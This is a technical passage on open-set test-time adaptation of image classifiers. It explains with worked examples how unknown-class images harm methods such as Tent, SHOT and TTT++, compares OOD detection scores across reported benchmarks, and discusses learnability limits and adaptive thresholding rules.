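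A wrong label can also produce a larger gradient than a right one. Write $q$ for the fraction inside the logarithm of the prototype loss, so that $L_{PC} = -\log q$. Its derivative with respect to the image's similarity to the chosen prototype is $-(1-q)/\delta$. The foggy dog described earlier has $q \approx 0.88$, so with $\delta = 0.1$ the derivative has size 1.2. An image of a house number with similarity 0.3 to "truck" and 0.2 to each of the nine other classes has a $q$ of only 0.23, and its derivative has size 7.7, more than six times as much. The gradient is larger because the loss pushes the network to correct a poor match, even when the label is wrong. Because all images share the network's weights, that correction also moves the features of real trucks and any features near them.

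A confidence threshold would exclude this house number, but Li and colleagues warn that no such threshold is guaranteed to exclude every image of an unknown class.

### Distribution alignment

Return to the channel with means 0 and 4, treat it as a one-dimensional feature, and suppose that the source data also had mean 0 and variance 1. The known-class images are then exactly where they should be, and the alignment loss ought to be zero. But the system estimates the target distribution from all the images and gets mean 2 and variance 5. The KL divergence is

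$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\log 5 - 1 + \frac{1}{5} + \frac{2^2}{5}\right] = \frac{1}{2}\log 5 \approx 0.80$$

Training can remove this loss by shifting and shrinking all the features together, which puts the known input at −0.89 again. It can also remove the loss by moving only the unknown images, from 4 to 0. That would keep classification intact but erase the difference between known and unknown images that a detector relies on.

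Aligning each class separately doesn't avoid the problem. Images of house numbers with the pseudo-label "truck" count towards the mean and covariance of the truck cluster, so the loss adjusts the cluster to compensate for images that don't belong in it.

### From one batch to the next

Most methods keep their updated parameters, so each batch is processed by a model that earlier batches have changed. In the three-class example, repeating the entropy step raises the first probability from 0.4 to 0.66 after five steps and to 0.93 after nine. A system that rejects any image whose highest probability is below 0.6 would reject this one at the start and accept it after the fifth step. Real networks update parameters shared by all images rather than adjusting one image's logits directly, but the effect can still build up as similar images keep arriving.

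A filter that selects which images the model learns from is part of the feedback loop. When a few images of unknown classes pass the filter, the update makes the model more confident about similar images, so more of them pass in the next batch. Distribution alignment has a slower version of the same problem because its running mean and covariance retain part of every contaminated batch.

### The 2023 comparison

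Li and colleagues measured the damage with a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. In each of five tests, they streamed the 10,000 images of CIFAR-10-C to the model, mixed with an equal number of strong OOD images. Each test used a different kind of strong OOD image: random noise, handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), Tiny ImageNet pictures from classes that CIFAR-10 lacks, or CIFAR-100-C. Every method used the same detector, which rejects an image whose features are too far from all the source prototypes.

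The table gives the harmonic mean of known-class accuracy and rejection accuracy, in per cent. SHOT combines entropy minimisation with pseudo-labels and a term that spreads predictions over the classes, and TTT++ aligns the mean and covariance of the features. The table leaves out Li and colleagues' own method, which gives unknown inputs their own prototypes and scored best in all five tests.

| Method | Noise | MNIST | SVHN | Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-100-C |
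|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 81.4 | 72.0 | 71.5 | 66.7 | 61.7 |
| Updated normalisation statistics | 85.1 | 84.8 | 86.3 | 74.4 | 74.4 |
| Tent | 32.8 | 61.3 | 73.8 | 72.4 | 70.1 |
| SHOT | 67.2 | 55.0 | 71.3 | 74.3 | 70.2 |
| TTT++ | 47.9 | 67.3 | 76.3 | 72.4 | 71.1 |
| TTAC | 70.4 | 80.9 | 79.2 | 74.3 | 73.7 |

Random noise harmed Tent the most of the five kinds of strong OOD input, even though it was the easiest to detect, with the unadapted model rejecting 99.97% of it. Tent ended with a rejection accuracy of 33.3% and a known-class accuracy of 32.2%, compared with 95.7% and 76.6% for updated statistics alone. Both methods normalise with test statistics, so contaminated statistics can't explain the gap, and Tent's entropy steps must be responsible for most of it. Tent also scored below updated statistics in the other four tests, so the steps did harm there too. On CIFAR-10-C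 without strong OOD images, the same steps raised accuracy from 74.2% to 76.7% with the detector on.

Li and colleagues conclude that distribution alignment generally withstands contamination better than self-training. They cite updated statistics and TTAC as examples of alignment, and Tent and SHOT as examples of self-training. TTT++ doesn't fit this conclusion well, because it is also an alignment method but lost 33 points to random noise.

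The size of the damage also depends on the model and the data. When Li and colleagues replaced the ResNet-50 with a vision transformer, Tent did slightly better than no adaptation when the unknown inputs were random noise (93.9% against 92.6%) but much worse when they were house numbers (60.0% against 85.2%). On ImageNet-C with house numbers, Tent raised known-class accuracy from 18.9% to 41.2% but lowered rejection accuracy from 87.8% to 45.5%.

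### Why adapting can still win

Known-class accuracy here counts wrongly rejected known images as errors, so turning on the detector alone lowered it from 70.6% to 68.6% when the unknown images were noise, to 60.9% with house numbers and to 52.7% with CIFAR-100-C. This loss comes from the detector's threshold rather than from learning. The detector sets the threshold by dividing the scores in the stream into two groups, and it rejects more known images when the unknown ones resemble them. Tent's known-class accuracy of 64.8% with CIFAR-100-C in the stream is therefore an improvement on the 52.7% with the detector alone, even though it is below the 70.6% without the detector.

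Updating the statistics beat no adaptation in all five tests because corruption hurts the unadapted model in two ways. It makes the model misclassify known images, and it moves their features away from the source prototypes, so the detector rejects many that the model would have classified correctly. A further test on CIFAR-10-C without strong OOD images shows both effects. With the detector off, updating the statistics raised accuracy from 70.6% to 79.7%. With the detector on, accuracy rose from 54.2% to 74.2%. The detector therefore lowered accuracy by 16.4 points for the unadapted model but by only 5.5 points for the model with updated statistics.

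Tent improves known-class accuracy only when the gain from new batch statistics exceeds the harm from the entropy steps. With CIFAR-100-C as the unknown data, the new statistics added 15.7 points and the entropy steps removed 3.6. With random noise, the gain was 8.0 points and the loss 44.4. The CIFAR-100-C images are themselves corrupted photographs, so their contribution to the batch statistics is partly useful, as with the foggy pickups, whereas the contribution from noise is not.

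Gao and colleagues measured accuracy without a rejection step, which shows the effect on classification more directly. They tested 15 corruptions in a row without resetting the model, with SVHN-C making up half of every batch. On CIFAR-10-C, accuracy was 81.7% for the unadapted model, 84.2% with updated statistics and 79.4% with Tent. AUROC for detecting the unknown images was 77.9%, 80.4% and 65.4%, respectively. Compared with the unadapted model, Tent lost about two points of accuracy but more than twelve of AUROC. On CIFAR-100-C, Tent's accuracy was 54.7%, slightly above the unadapted model's 53.3% but below the 57.2% reached with updated statistics alone.

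### When the harm outweighs the benefit

These comparisons don't separate the benefit of learning from images of known classes from the harm of learning from unknown ones. To separate the two, Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Noisy Test-Time Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, ran each method three times and changed only the images it could learn from. The first run used all test images, the second used those that a detector classified as known, and the third used only images that truly belonged to known classes. The third run requires labels that no deployed system has, but it shows how much perfect filtering could help.

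The model was CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with short texts that name the classes. An image is "unknown" if its class is not among those named for the task, even if CLIP's original training data included that class. The detector uses the highest softmax probability as its score and adapts its threshold to the stream. The table shows harmonic means for CIFAR-10 mixed equally with unknown images, averaged over four sources of unknown images (house numbers, textures and two collections of scenes). A frozen CLIP with the same detector reached 86.5%.

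| Method | Learns from all images | Learns from images the detector passed | Learns from known images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 69.4 | 77.8 | 89.3 |
| SoTTA | 85.5 | 86.9 | 89.7 |
| TPT | 80.9 | 85.7 | 88.2 |

Tent scored 2.9 points above the frozen model when it learned from known images alone, but 8.7 points below it when the detector chose the images. Cao and colleagues conclude that the unknown images the detector missed did more harm than the known images did good. The detector also discards some known images, which may explain part of the difference. The runs in the first and last columns both include every known image, so comparing them avoids this problem. In that comparison, the unknown images lowered Tent's score by 19.9 points.

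SoTTA, which learns only from the images in a memory bank with the most confident predictions, lost much less. TPT adjusts the text prompt for one image at a time and then resets it, so mistakes can't build up. It still finished slightly below the frozen model when the detector chose its images. A single update on an image of an unknown class can apparently make that image harder to reject.

Tent's losses were almost entirely in rejecting unknown images. When those images were house numbers and Tent learned from the images the detector selected, its known-class accuracy was 87.2%, compared with 83.6% for the frozen model, but its rejection accuracy was only 52.9%, compared with 98.4%. When the unknown images were textures, however, Tent had a higher harmonic mean than the frozen model, 89.1% against 86.7%.

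These were ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, but Cao and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10-C at its mildest severity, with house numbers as the inputs of unknown classes. Tent raised known-class accuracy from 74.1% to 80.3%, but rejection accuracy dropped from 98.2% to 57.9%.

To find out how a good detector fails, Cao and colleagues recorded the gradients in the last normalisation layer of CLIP's image encoder during the house-number test. At first the detector caught nearly all the unknown images, but the few it missed produced much larger gradients than the known images, often by a factor of ten. Then the model became more confident on unknown images and the detector missed more of them, while their gradients stayed large. Finally the gradients shrank because the model had fitted the unknown images, and by then it could hardly tell them from known ones.

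The entropy derivative suggests one reason for the difference in size. For probabilities of 0.999, 0.0005 and 0.0005, typical of an easily recognised image, the derivative for the leading class has a magnitude of 0.008. For 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the magnitude is 0.31, about forty times as large. A model that already classifies most known images confidently therefore learns little from them, and a few mistakes made with moderate confidence can dominate the update.

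Whether adaptation helps also depends on the proportion of unknown images and on how much adaptation can improve accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Tent beat the frozen model when unknown images made up a quarter of the stream (88.7% against 86.4%) but did worse when they made up half. On CIFAR-100, it was still slightly ahead at one half (61.4% against 60.6%) and fell behind at three quarters. On ImageNet, it was already marginally behind at one quarter. Tent had gained nothing on ImageNet even when it learned only from known images (64.5% against 64.7% for the frozen model), so there was no improvement to offset the harm from unknown ones. Cao and colleagues therefore leave the classifier frozen and train only a separate noise detector.

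## Scores for telling an unknown class from a changed appearance

The detector that Cao and colleagues tested scored each image by its highest softmax probability. Most OOD scores likewise come from numbers the classifier computes anyway, either the logits $l$ or the features $z$. Four are especially common. Written so that a higher value means "more likely unknown", they are

$$s_{\text{MSP}} = 1 - \max_c p_c, \qquad s_{\text{ent}} = H(p)$$

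$$s_{\text{energy}} = -\log \sum_c e^{l_c}, \qquad s_{\text{proto}} = 1 - \max_c \frac{\langle z, w_c \rangle}{\|z\|\,\|w_c\|}$$

MSP stands for maximum softmax probability, and $H(p)$ is the entropy of the prediction, the quantity that Tent minimises. In the last score, $w_c$ is the prototype of class $c$, here its weight vector in the classifier's final layer, and the angle brackets denote an inner product.

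Take two images with logits (2, 1, 0) and (6, 5, 4). The second set is the first plus 4, so both images get the same probabilities, with an MSP score of 0.33 and an entropy of 0.83, and no threshold on either score can separate them. Their energies are −2.41 and −6.41, which makes the first image look less familiar. Energy keeps the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. Since $\log p_c = l_c + s_{\text{energy}}$, it can also be written as

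$$s_{\text{energy}} = -\max_c l_c + \log \max_c p_c$$

The first term alone is a score in its own right, called Max-Logit.

The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so adding 100 to every logit of a training image would leave it unchanged. Because the loss doesn't directly reward a higher overall logit level for known classes, only experiments can show whether that level is related to familiarity.

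The prototype score does not depend on the length of the feature vector $z$. In a classifier without offsets, doubling $z$ turns logits of (2, 1, 0) into (4, 2, 0). The MSP score falls from 0.33 to 0.13 and the energy from −2.41 to −4.14, but the angles between $z$ and the prototypes stay the same.

### Why fog moves every score

All four scores depend on the image only through $z$, and fog changes $z$ too. Suppose a classifier knows dogs, cats and trucks and produces these logits:

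| Image | Logits (dog, cat, truck) | MSP score | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear dog | (6, 1, 0) | 0.01 | −6.01 |
| Dog in fog | (3, 2, 1) | 0.33 | −3.41 |
| Clear wolf | (4, 3, 1) | 0.29 | −4.35 |

The foggy dog looks more unknown than the wolf on both scores because the fog has weakened the evidence for "dog", while the wolf's ears and fur are still clearly visible.

In real networks, too, known images usually produce longer feature vectors than unknown ones, which is one reason logit-based scores work. But in *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found the opposite at the start of adaptation on Tiny-ImageNet-C, where known and unknown images carry the same corruption. Using feature length as the score gave an AUROC of 48.3% on Gaussian noise, the first corruption in their stream, which is slightly worse than guessing. They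 have no explanation for the reversal.

### The ImageNet-OOD experiments

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky built their dataset of unknown classes to find out which kind of shift a detector reacts to. They ran nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. For known classes with a changed appearance, they used ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R (30,000 cartoons, sculptures, toys and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes) and ImageNet-Sketch (50,000 sketches covering all 1,000 classes). The images of unknown classes were ordinary photographs.

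The table gives AUROC for six of the detectors, averaged over the networks. Max-Cosine is the prototype score above. The Mahalanobis score is $\min_c (z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c)$, the distance from $z$ to the nearest class mean $\mu_c$, scaled by the feature covariance $\Sigma$. ViM combines features with logits. The last column uses OpenImage-O, an older set of unknown images from another source, instead of ImageNet-OOD.

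| Detector | ImageNet-C vs ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R vs ImageNet-OOD | Sketch vs ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet vs ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet vs OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 55.5 | 48.0 | 46.4 | 79.8 | 84.6 |
| Max-Logit | 52.3 | 40.4 | 41.0 | 80.5 | 87.9 |
| Energy | 51.5 | 38.9 | 39.9 | 79.9 | 87.6 |
| Max-Cosine | 55.4 | 36.3 | 38.0 | 80.7 | 85.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 43.6 | 37.8 | 30.7 | 64.8 | 76.0 |
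| ViM | 46.4 | 35.9 | 31.8 | 79.8 | 88.9 |

An AUROC below 50% means the detector tends to score a sketch of a known class as more likely to be OOD than a photograph of an unknown class. All nine detectors were below 50% on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, and plain MSP scored highest. On clean images the newer detectors improved on MSP by less than one point, although ViM had been 4.3 points ahead on OpenImage-O. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky attribute that lead to differences in style between OpenImage-O and ImageNet, such as OpenImage-O's texture-like pictures, which ViM gives high OOD scores.

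Detectors might flag a sculpture of a dog more readily than a photograph of a capacitor simply because the sculpture is further from the training images. To control for this, they measured each image's distance to its nearest ImageNet neighbour, using a separate network trained without labels on other photographs. They then split ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 subsets each by that distance. At equal distance, energy, ViM and another recent detector, ReAct, still flagged the renditions more readily than the new classes. For MSP, the difference wasn't statistically significant.

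Two smaller checks support this. In the first, the model still classified a photograph of an ostrich correctly, with 98% confidence, after the image was zoomed in. Before the zoom, every score tested ranked the photograph as more familiar than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images. Afterwards, that share was 95.3% for MSP, 83.7% for energy and 61.6% for ViM. The second check used networks with random weights. Nothing is in-distribution for such networks, so detectors should perform at chance. They did so on ImageNet-OOD, but they scored blurred images as unknown and noisy ones as known. Some of their reaction to corruption therefore comes from the network's structure rather than its training.

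When the threshold is set to reject 75% of the ImageNet-OOD images, MSP also discards 18% of the clean ImageNet images that the model classifies correctly and 53.6% of the correctly classified images in ImageNet-C. The shares are 19.3% and 67.4% for energy, and 22.2% and 85.3% for ViM. These discarded images would have been useful for self-training.

Energy has another drawback here. Its AUROC on clean images is almost the same as MSP's, but it is slightly worse at separating unknown images from correctly classified known ones (85.4% against 86.9%). It is better at separating unknown images from misclassified known ones (62.4% against 54.7%), because it ranks the misclassified images as more familiar. That is an improvement by the class rule, but a method that trains on its own predictions will then train on more wrong labels, such as dogs labelled "cat".

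These experiments are harsher than the usual test of open-set adaptation in one respect, because only the known images had a changed appearance. A detector that reacts to appearance therefore tends to mistake known images for unknown ones. In the usual test, a change such as fog affects both known and unknown images and raises the scores of both, so the detector gets worse only to the extent that the two groups' scores move closer together. The experiments also used frozen networks, whereas adaptation could undo part of the shift.

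### Subtracting the style

If a score mixes class and style, one could try to measure the style separately and take it out. Yang, Zhou and Liu do this with SEM, a score they proposed along with full-spectrum detection. They assume that the features $x$ combine a semantic part $x_s$ and a non-semantic part $x_n$ that are statistically independent, so that $p(x) = p(x_s)\,p(x_n)$. Then

$$\text{SEM}(x) = \log p(x_s) = \log p(x) - \log p(x_n)$$

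A high value here means "known", so the OOD score is its negative.

The method estimates $p(x)$ from the network's top-layer features and $p(x_n)$ from the mean and standard deviation of each first-layer channel, computed over all positions in the image. Earlier work on style transfer had found that such statistics capture an image's style and little of its content. The method reduces both vectors to at most 50 dimensions and estimates each density with a Gaussian mixture fitted to the training images, using one component per class for $x$ and three for $x_n$. A short fine-tuning phase makes the style statistics of the training images more compact and pushes those of artificially blended images away.

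Suppose $\log p(x)$ is −10 for a clear dog, −18 for a foggy dog and −16 for a clear wolf. By these values alone, the foggy dog again looks most like an unknown class. If $\log p(x_n)$ is −4 for the two clear images and −12 for the foggy one, SEM is −6 for both dogs and −12 for the wolf, which correctly separates the wolf from the dogs.

In the digit benchmark, where the known images include handwritten digits and photographed house numbers, SEM reached an AUROC of 88.5% against the near unknowns (letters and clothing), compared with 69.8% for the Mahalanobis score, 36.1% for MSP and 31.6% for energy. With chest X-rays as the known images, SEM reached 97.2% and Mahalanobis 80.0%. SEM's lead over Mahalanobis was smaller for CIFAR-10, at 75.7% to 72.5%, and SEM was slightly behind Mahalanobis on the far unknowns of the X-ray benchmark.

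Not much of this success comes from the subtraction, though. In the ablation on digits, $p(x)$ alone scored 87.3% on near unknowns, and subtracting the style term added 1.2 points, so most of the near-unknown score seems to come from the density model on top-layer features. On far unknowns, the subtraction raised AUROC from 60.8% to 69.7%, but the style statistics alone scored 72.6%.

A score based on style statistics, which ignores what the picture shows, could top older benchmarks. When Yang, Zhou and Liu left out the shifted digits, as those benchmarks did, $p(x_n)$ alone separated handwritten digits from near unknowns with an AUROC of 99.8%, better than every real detector they tried.

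The independence assumption is doubtful for natural images, since ships often appear with blue water and frogs with green leaves. Adaptation also poses a problem. If every image in a batch has the same fog, $\log p(x_n)$ is roughly the same for all of them, so subtracting it hardly changes their order. SEM can help when style differs between known and unknown images, but it helps much less when both have the same corruption.

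### The best possible threshold

Zhao and colleagues measured this shared-corruption case. They computed entropy and energy with a WideResNet-40, a common small network, on streams of known and unknown images with the same corruptions at the highest severity. The unknown images came from SVHN-C for the CIFAR tests and from ImageNet-O-C for the other two. They then tried every possible threshold and used the true labels to pick the best one, which no deployed system could do. The table shows the percentage of images correctly sorted into known and unknown with that threshold and with three rules that divide the scores into two groups without labels.

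| Sorting rule | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | Tiny-ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, best threshold | 76.0 | 70.2 | 59.9 | 67.1 |
| Energy, best threshold | 75.4 | 68.8 | 60.5 | 65.4 |
| Entropy, k-means clustering | 70.2 | 67.7 | 56.8 | 58.3 |
| Energy, k-means clustering | 73.9 | 65.9 | 56.8 | 55.0 |
| Gaussian mixture | 74.7 | 70.7 | 59.2 | 55.4 |

How good these figures are depends on the mix of known and unknown classes. Zhao and colleagues use batches of 100 images from known classes and 100 from unknown classes in their main experiments. If the same mix was used here, guessing would get 50%, and a result of 76% means that 48 of every 200 images are put in the wrong group. A method that trains the two groups in opposite directions would train on those 48 images in the wrong direction.

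The ImageNet-C column is less reliable. The paper doesn't say what proportion of the images in its 64-image batches are from known classes. If two thirds were, accepting every image would already score 66.7%. All five scores are also whole multiples of 1/240, as they would be if they came from only 240 images. Picking the best threshold after the fact inflates a score more when the sample is small.

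A simple model explains why even the best threshold does so poorly. Suppose the scores of known images follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of unknown images follow one with mean $d > 0$ and the same standard deviation. If the two groups are equally common, the best threshold is $d/2$, where the two curves cross. It puts a share $\Phi(d/2)$ of each group on the correct side, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. When the means are one standard deviation apart, that share is $\Phi(0.5) \approx 69\%$. Raising the threshold past $d/2$ classifies more known images correctly, but it misclassifies an even larger number of unknown ones.

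Under this model, the best results for CIFAR-10-C correspond to a gap of about 1.4 standard deviations, and those for Tiny-ImageNet-C to about 0.5. Sorting 95% of inputs correctly would require a gap of 3.3. Choosing the threshold better can recover at most the few points between the automatic rules and the best threshold, at least on the first three datasets. Larger gains would require a different score or a different model.

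The percentages are misleading when the numbers of known and unknown images are unequal. With 10% unknown images and a gap of 1, accepting every image is right 90% of the time and using the best threshold is right 90.1% of the time, even though the score is as informative as before.

The "best threshold" is also an upper limit only for methods that apply one fixed cutoff to a single score. On CIFAR-100-C, the Gaussian mixture did slightly better than either best threshold. This is possible if the mixture is refitted to each batch, because the cutoff can then change with the corruption.

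### What unlabelled data leave open

Better scores might raise these numbers, but one limit would remain with any score. Suppose two developers train the same CIFAR-10 classifier. One wants pickups to count as trucks, while the other follows Krizhevsky's documentation and wants them rejected.

- The training data contain no pickups, so both developers have identical images and labels, and the developers' wishes about pickups appear nowhere in them.
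- After deployment both systems receive the same stream of images, without labels.
- A detector's decisions depend only on the training data and the stream, apart from any random numbers it uses.

The detector must then reject the same expected share $r$ of the pickups for both developers. Its error rate on pickups is $r$ for the first and $1 - r$ for the second. The two rates add up to 100%, so at least one developer gets an error rate of 50% or more, however many unlabelled pickups are available.

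Resolving this ambiguity requires either giving up the first premise or adding an assumption that links appearance to labels. A list of class names or a few labelled pickups would resolve it directly. Detectors instead add an assumption, for example that a new class lies further from the training images than a known class in bad weather does. This assumption fits house numbers among animals and vehicles well, but it doesn't fit pickups or dogs in thick fog.

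Formal work on the question uses probably approximately correct (PAC) learning theory. In this theory, a problem is learnable if some algorithm, given enough examples, will with high probability come close to the lowest achievable error. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, study learners whose training data contain no unknown classes. They derive a necessary condition for learnability and use it to prove that no algorithm can succeed in several scenarios. They also note that some conditions of these impossibility theorems may not hold in practice, and they give theoretical support for some existing detectors.

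Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the existing theory too pessimistic given how well detection often works. They distinguish uniform learnability, where one sample size must be enough for every case, from non-uniform learnability, where the sample size may depend on the case. For example, suppose there is a gap between the known and unknown classes. A finite number of examples is enough to find any particular gap, but no single number is enough for all gaps, because they can be arbitrarily narrow. Several problems that are not uniformly learnable are non-uniformly learnable, and they provide algorithms and sample sizes for the learnable cases.

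This answers the claim that detection is hopeless in general, but it doesn't help the two developers, because more examples wouldn't give them the information they're missing. A system that adapts at test time is somewhat better placed than the learners Fang and colleagues study, since it does see images of unknown classes, mixed in with the rest. It can notice a new cluster in the stream, but it can't tell from the stream whether the cluster is a new class or a known class in new conditions.

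### The wrong question?

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that using a classifier to detect novel inputs is misconceived. Feature-based scores such as the Mahalanobis distance measure how far the features are from those seen in training, and logit-based scores measure how unsure the model is about which known label to assign. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution. The model can be unsure about an ambiguous picture of a known class, and a classifier for cats and dogs may be confident about an airplane that has some feature that separates cats from dogs.

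Their first evidence concerns features that the classifier never learned. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A network can separate cats from airplanes and trucks without learning features that distinguish cats from dogs, and in this one the features of the two animals overlapped heavily. The Mahalanobis score separated the dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 53.7%.

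To measure this effect in larger models, Li, Lu and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet and fitted a linear classifier to their features, using examples of both known and unknown images. A real detector has no examples of the unknown images. Even with this advantage, the "oracle" classifier couldn't separate the two groups cleanly on the harder unknown datasets. They call the remaining error irreducible, which is a little too strong, because a non-linear rule on the same features might do better.

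The Mahalanobis distance counts all directions in feature space, including those that don't distinguish known from unknown inputs. A second experiment kept only the 32 to 256 principal components that worked best for a given unknown dataset, which raised AUROC on that dataset by more than 10 points on average. But the choice didn't transfer to other datasets. With one vision transformer, the components that helped on ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and of plant and animal photographs. Developers therefore face the same problem here, because the useful components depend on which unknown inputs will turn up.

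Li, Lu and colleagues also reject the usual remedies, such as larger models, ensembles and training with sample outliers, because none of them changes what is being measured. They concede that current detectors sometimes achieve reasonable results on benchmarks. The defence of those detectors is that a score can measure the wrong thing and still correlate with the right one, as MSP does with its 79.8% on ImageNet-OOD. The strength of that correlation has to be measured separately for each pair of known and unknown data. Adaptation doesn't obviously fix the problem either, since a loss built on known-class predictions does no more than before to make the network learn what separates cats from dogs.

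### Combining two scores

If each score fails on different images, a combination might fail on fewer. Hu, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, present a method called UAPA that adds an uncertainty term to the prototype score. It computes $s_{\text{proto}}$ with a copy of the original model whose weights stay fixed, so the method's own mistakes can't feed back into that part through the weights. The uncertainty term comes from the adapting model's logits:

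$$U = \frac{C}{\sum_c \left(\log(1 + e^{l_c}) + 1\right) + \epsilon}$$

$C$ is the number of classes and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Larger logits count as more evidence and lower $U$. The score is 0.42 for the logits (2, 1, 0) and 0.17 for (6, 5, 4), so like energy, it separates the two images that softmax can't. Hu and colleagues point out that $U$ therefore depends on the arbitrary level of the logits and shouldn't be treated as a calibrated measure of what the model doesn't know.

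UAPA then rescales $U$ within each batch so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest almost 1, and takes a weighted average with a fixed threshold $\tau$:

$$S = \lambda\, s_{\text{proto}} + (1 - \lambda)\, \tilde{U}, \qquad \text{reject if } S \geq \tau$$

If both parts of the score rank a known and an unknown image correctly, the combined score does too, whatever the weighting. If they disagree, the result depends on $\lambda$. For example, if the unknown image is 0.2 higher than the known one on the prototype score but 0.3 lower on uncertainty, the combined score ranks the pair correctly only if $\lambda$ exceeds 0.6.

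The rescaling makes each decision depend on the rest of the batch. With the settings for Tiny-ImageNet-C and a ResNet-50, $\lambda = 0.9$ and $\tau = 0.65$, an image with a prototype score of 0.65 is rejected if it is the most uncertain in its batch (combined score 0.685) and accepted if it is the least uncertain (0.585). The most uncertain image gets the maximum rescaled uncertainty even when the batch contains no unknown images.

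The ablation removes one part of the score at a time and keeps the rest of the method unchanged. The unknown images come from SVHN-C. Accuracy covers only the known images, with no rejection step.

| Score | CIFAR-10-C: accuracy | AUROC | OSCR | CIFAR-100-C: accuracy | AUROC | OSCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 84.5 | 96.2 | 82.3 | 60.1 | 93.3 | 58.1 |
| Prototype only | 84.9 | 89.9 | 79.1 | 57.0 | 94.3 | 55.5 |
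| Uncertainty only | 78.5 | 85.4 | 69.2 | 53.6 | 90.1 | 50.2 |

On CIFAR-10-C, the uncertainty term raised AUROC by 6.3 points and slightly lowered accuracy. On CIFAR-100-C, it lowered AUROC by 1.1 points and raised accuracy by 3.2. OSCR improved on both datasets, so the combination is worth having, but the table doesn't show that uncertainty consistently helps detect unknown images. The prototype part has a larger effect on every measure.

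These figures measure the model after it has adapted with each score. Hu and colleagues don't report how many images each version sorted correctly during adaptation, and all the figures come from a single random seed. When they replaced the combined score with a Gaussian mixture and kept everything else, AUROC fell by only 0.5 points on CIFAR-10-C and 1.0 on CIFAR-100-C. Tent's AUROC on the same datasets was 67.8% and 59.4%, so most of UAPA's advantage over Tent must come from UAPA's training losses.

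House numbers are also an easy unknown for a model trained to recognize animals and vehicles. In a harder test, Hu and colleagues split the CIFAR classes, treating 80% as known and 20% as unknown. UAPA had the highest AUROC of the eleven methods they compared, at 64.3%. Under the normal model above, that corresponds to a gap of about half a standard deviation. The best threshold would then correctly sort about 60% of an equal mix of known and unknown inputs.

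## Rules for choosing which samples to learn from

UAPA compares its score with a fixed threshold, so it may reject many dogs when fog raises all the scores. Li and colleagues recompute the threshold as the images arrive. They assume the scores form two humps, a low one for known classes and a high one for unknown classes, and look for the threshold that best separates them.

### Cutting between two humps

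Their score is the distance from an image's features to the nearest source prototype. The search tries every cut $\tau$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Each cut divides the scores into a low group and a high group, and the rule keeps the cut that leaves the least spread within the two groups:

$$\tau^* = \arg\min_{\tau}\left[\mathrm{Var}\{s_i : s_i \le \tau\} + \mathrm{Var}\{s_i : s_i > \tau\}\right]$$

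Suppose seven images score 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80. These are the three best places to cut:

| Cut between | Variance below | Variance above | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 and 0.25 | 0.0017 | 0.0430 | 0.0446 |
| 0.25 and 0.60 | 0.0031 | 0.0067 | 0.0098 |
| 0.60 and 0.70 | 0.0314 | 0.0025 | 0.0339 |

The rule accepts the first four images and rejects the other three. Every cutoff from 0.25 to 0.59 produces the same two groups, so the formula doesn't determine whether the rule would accept a later image that scores 0.40. A gap this wide is rare with hundreds of scores.

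Li and colleagues compute the threshold from a running window of 512 scores, which is two batches in their CIFAR-10-C tests and four in their ImageNet-C tests. When they shuffled the stream in four different ways, the harmonic mean with CIFAR-100-C as the unknown data stayed between 78.7% and 80.1%. But a random shuffle keeps known and unknown samples close to half and half in every window, so the test doesn't cover a camera stream with no unknown inputs for an hour and then many at once.

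Images near the threshold are the most likely to be on the wrong side, so the method excludes the half of each batch nearest to it from prototype clustering. With a threshold of 0.42, it would exclude the images at 0.20, 0.25 and 0.60. It still gives an answer for all three, and it still uses the two accepted images, at 0.20 and 0.25, in distribution alignment, its second training loss.

When Li and colleagues raised the share of images their method uses for clustering from 25% to 100%, with CIFAR-100-C as the unknown data, known-class accuracy fell from 75.0% to 69.1% and rejection accuracy rose from 79.8% to 87.5%. Including borderline images in the clustering apparently made the model better at rejecting and worse at classifying. The harmonic mean of the two accuracies changed little, and Li and colleagues found the method insensitive to the share.

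The adaptive threshold also did better than fixed thresholds between 0.1 and 0.9. A harder test mixed three corruptions with three kinds of strong OOD input, which blurred the humps. The full method still reached a harmonic mean of 88.9%, compared with 82.1% for updating the normalisation statistics, and the humps were well separated by the end. That result depends on the training losses as well as the threshold.

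### Streams with few unknown inputs, or none

The rule always produces two groups, even if the stream contains only one. Take five images that score 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30, all from known classes. Their variance as a single group is 0.0050. Splitting off either the lowest two or the lowest three reduces the sum of the group variances to 0.0023. The rule therefore rejects two or three images that it should have accepted.

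More data doesn't fix this. If the scores of a large known-class stream follow a single normal distribution, the best cut is exactly at the mean, and the rule rejects half the stream.

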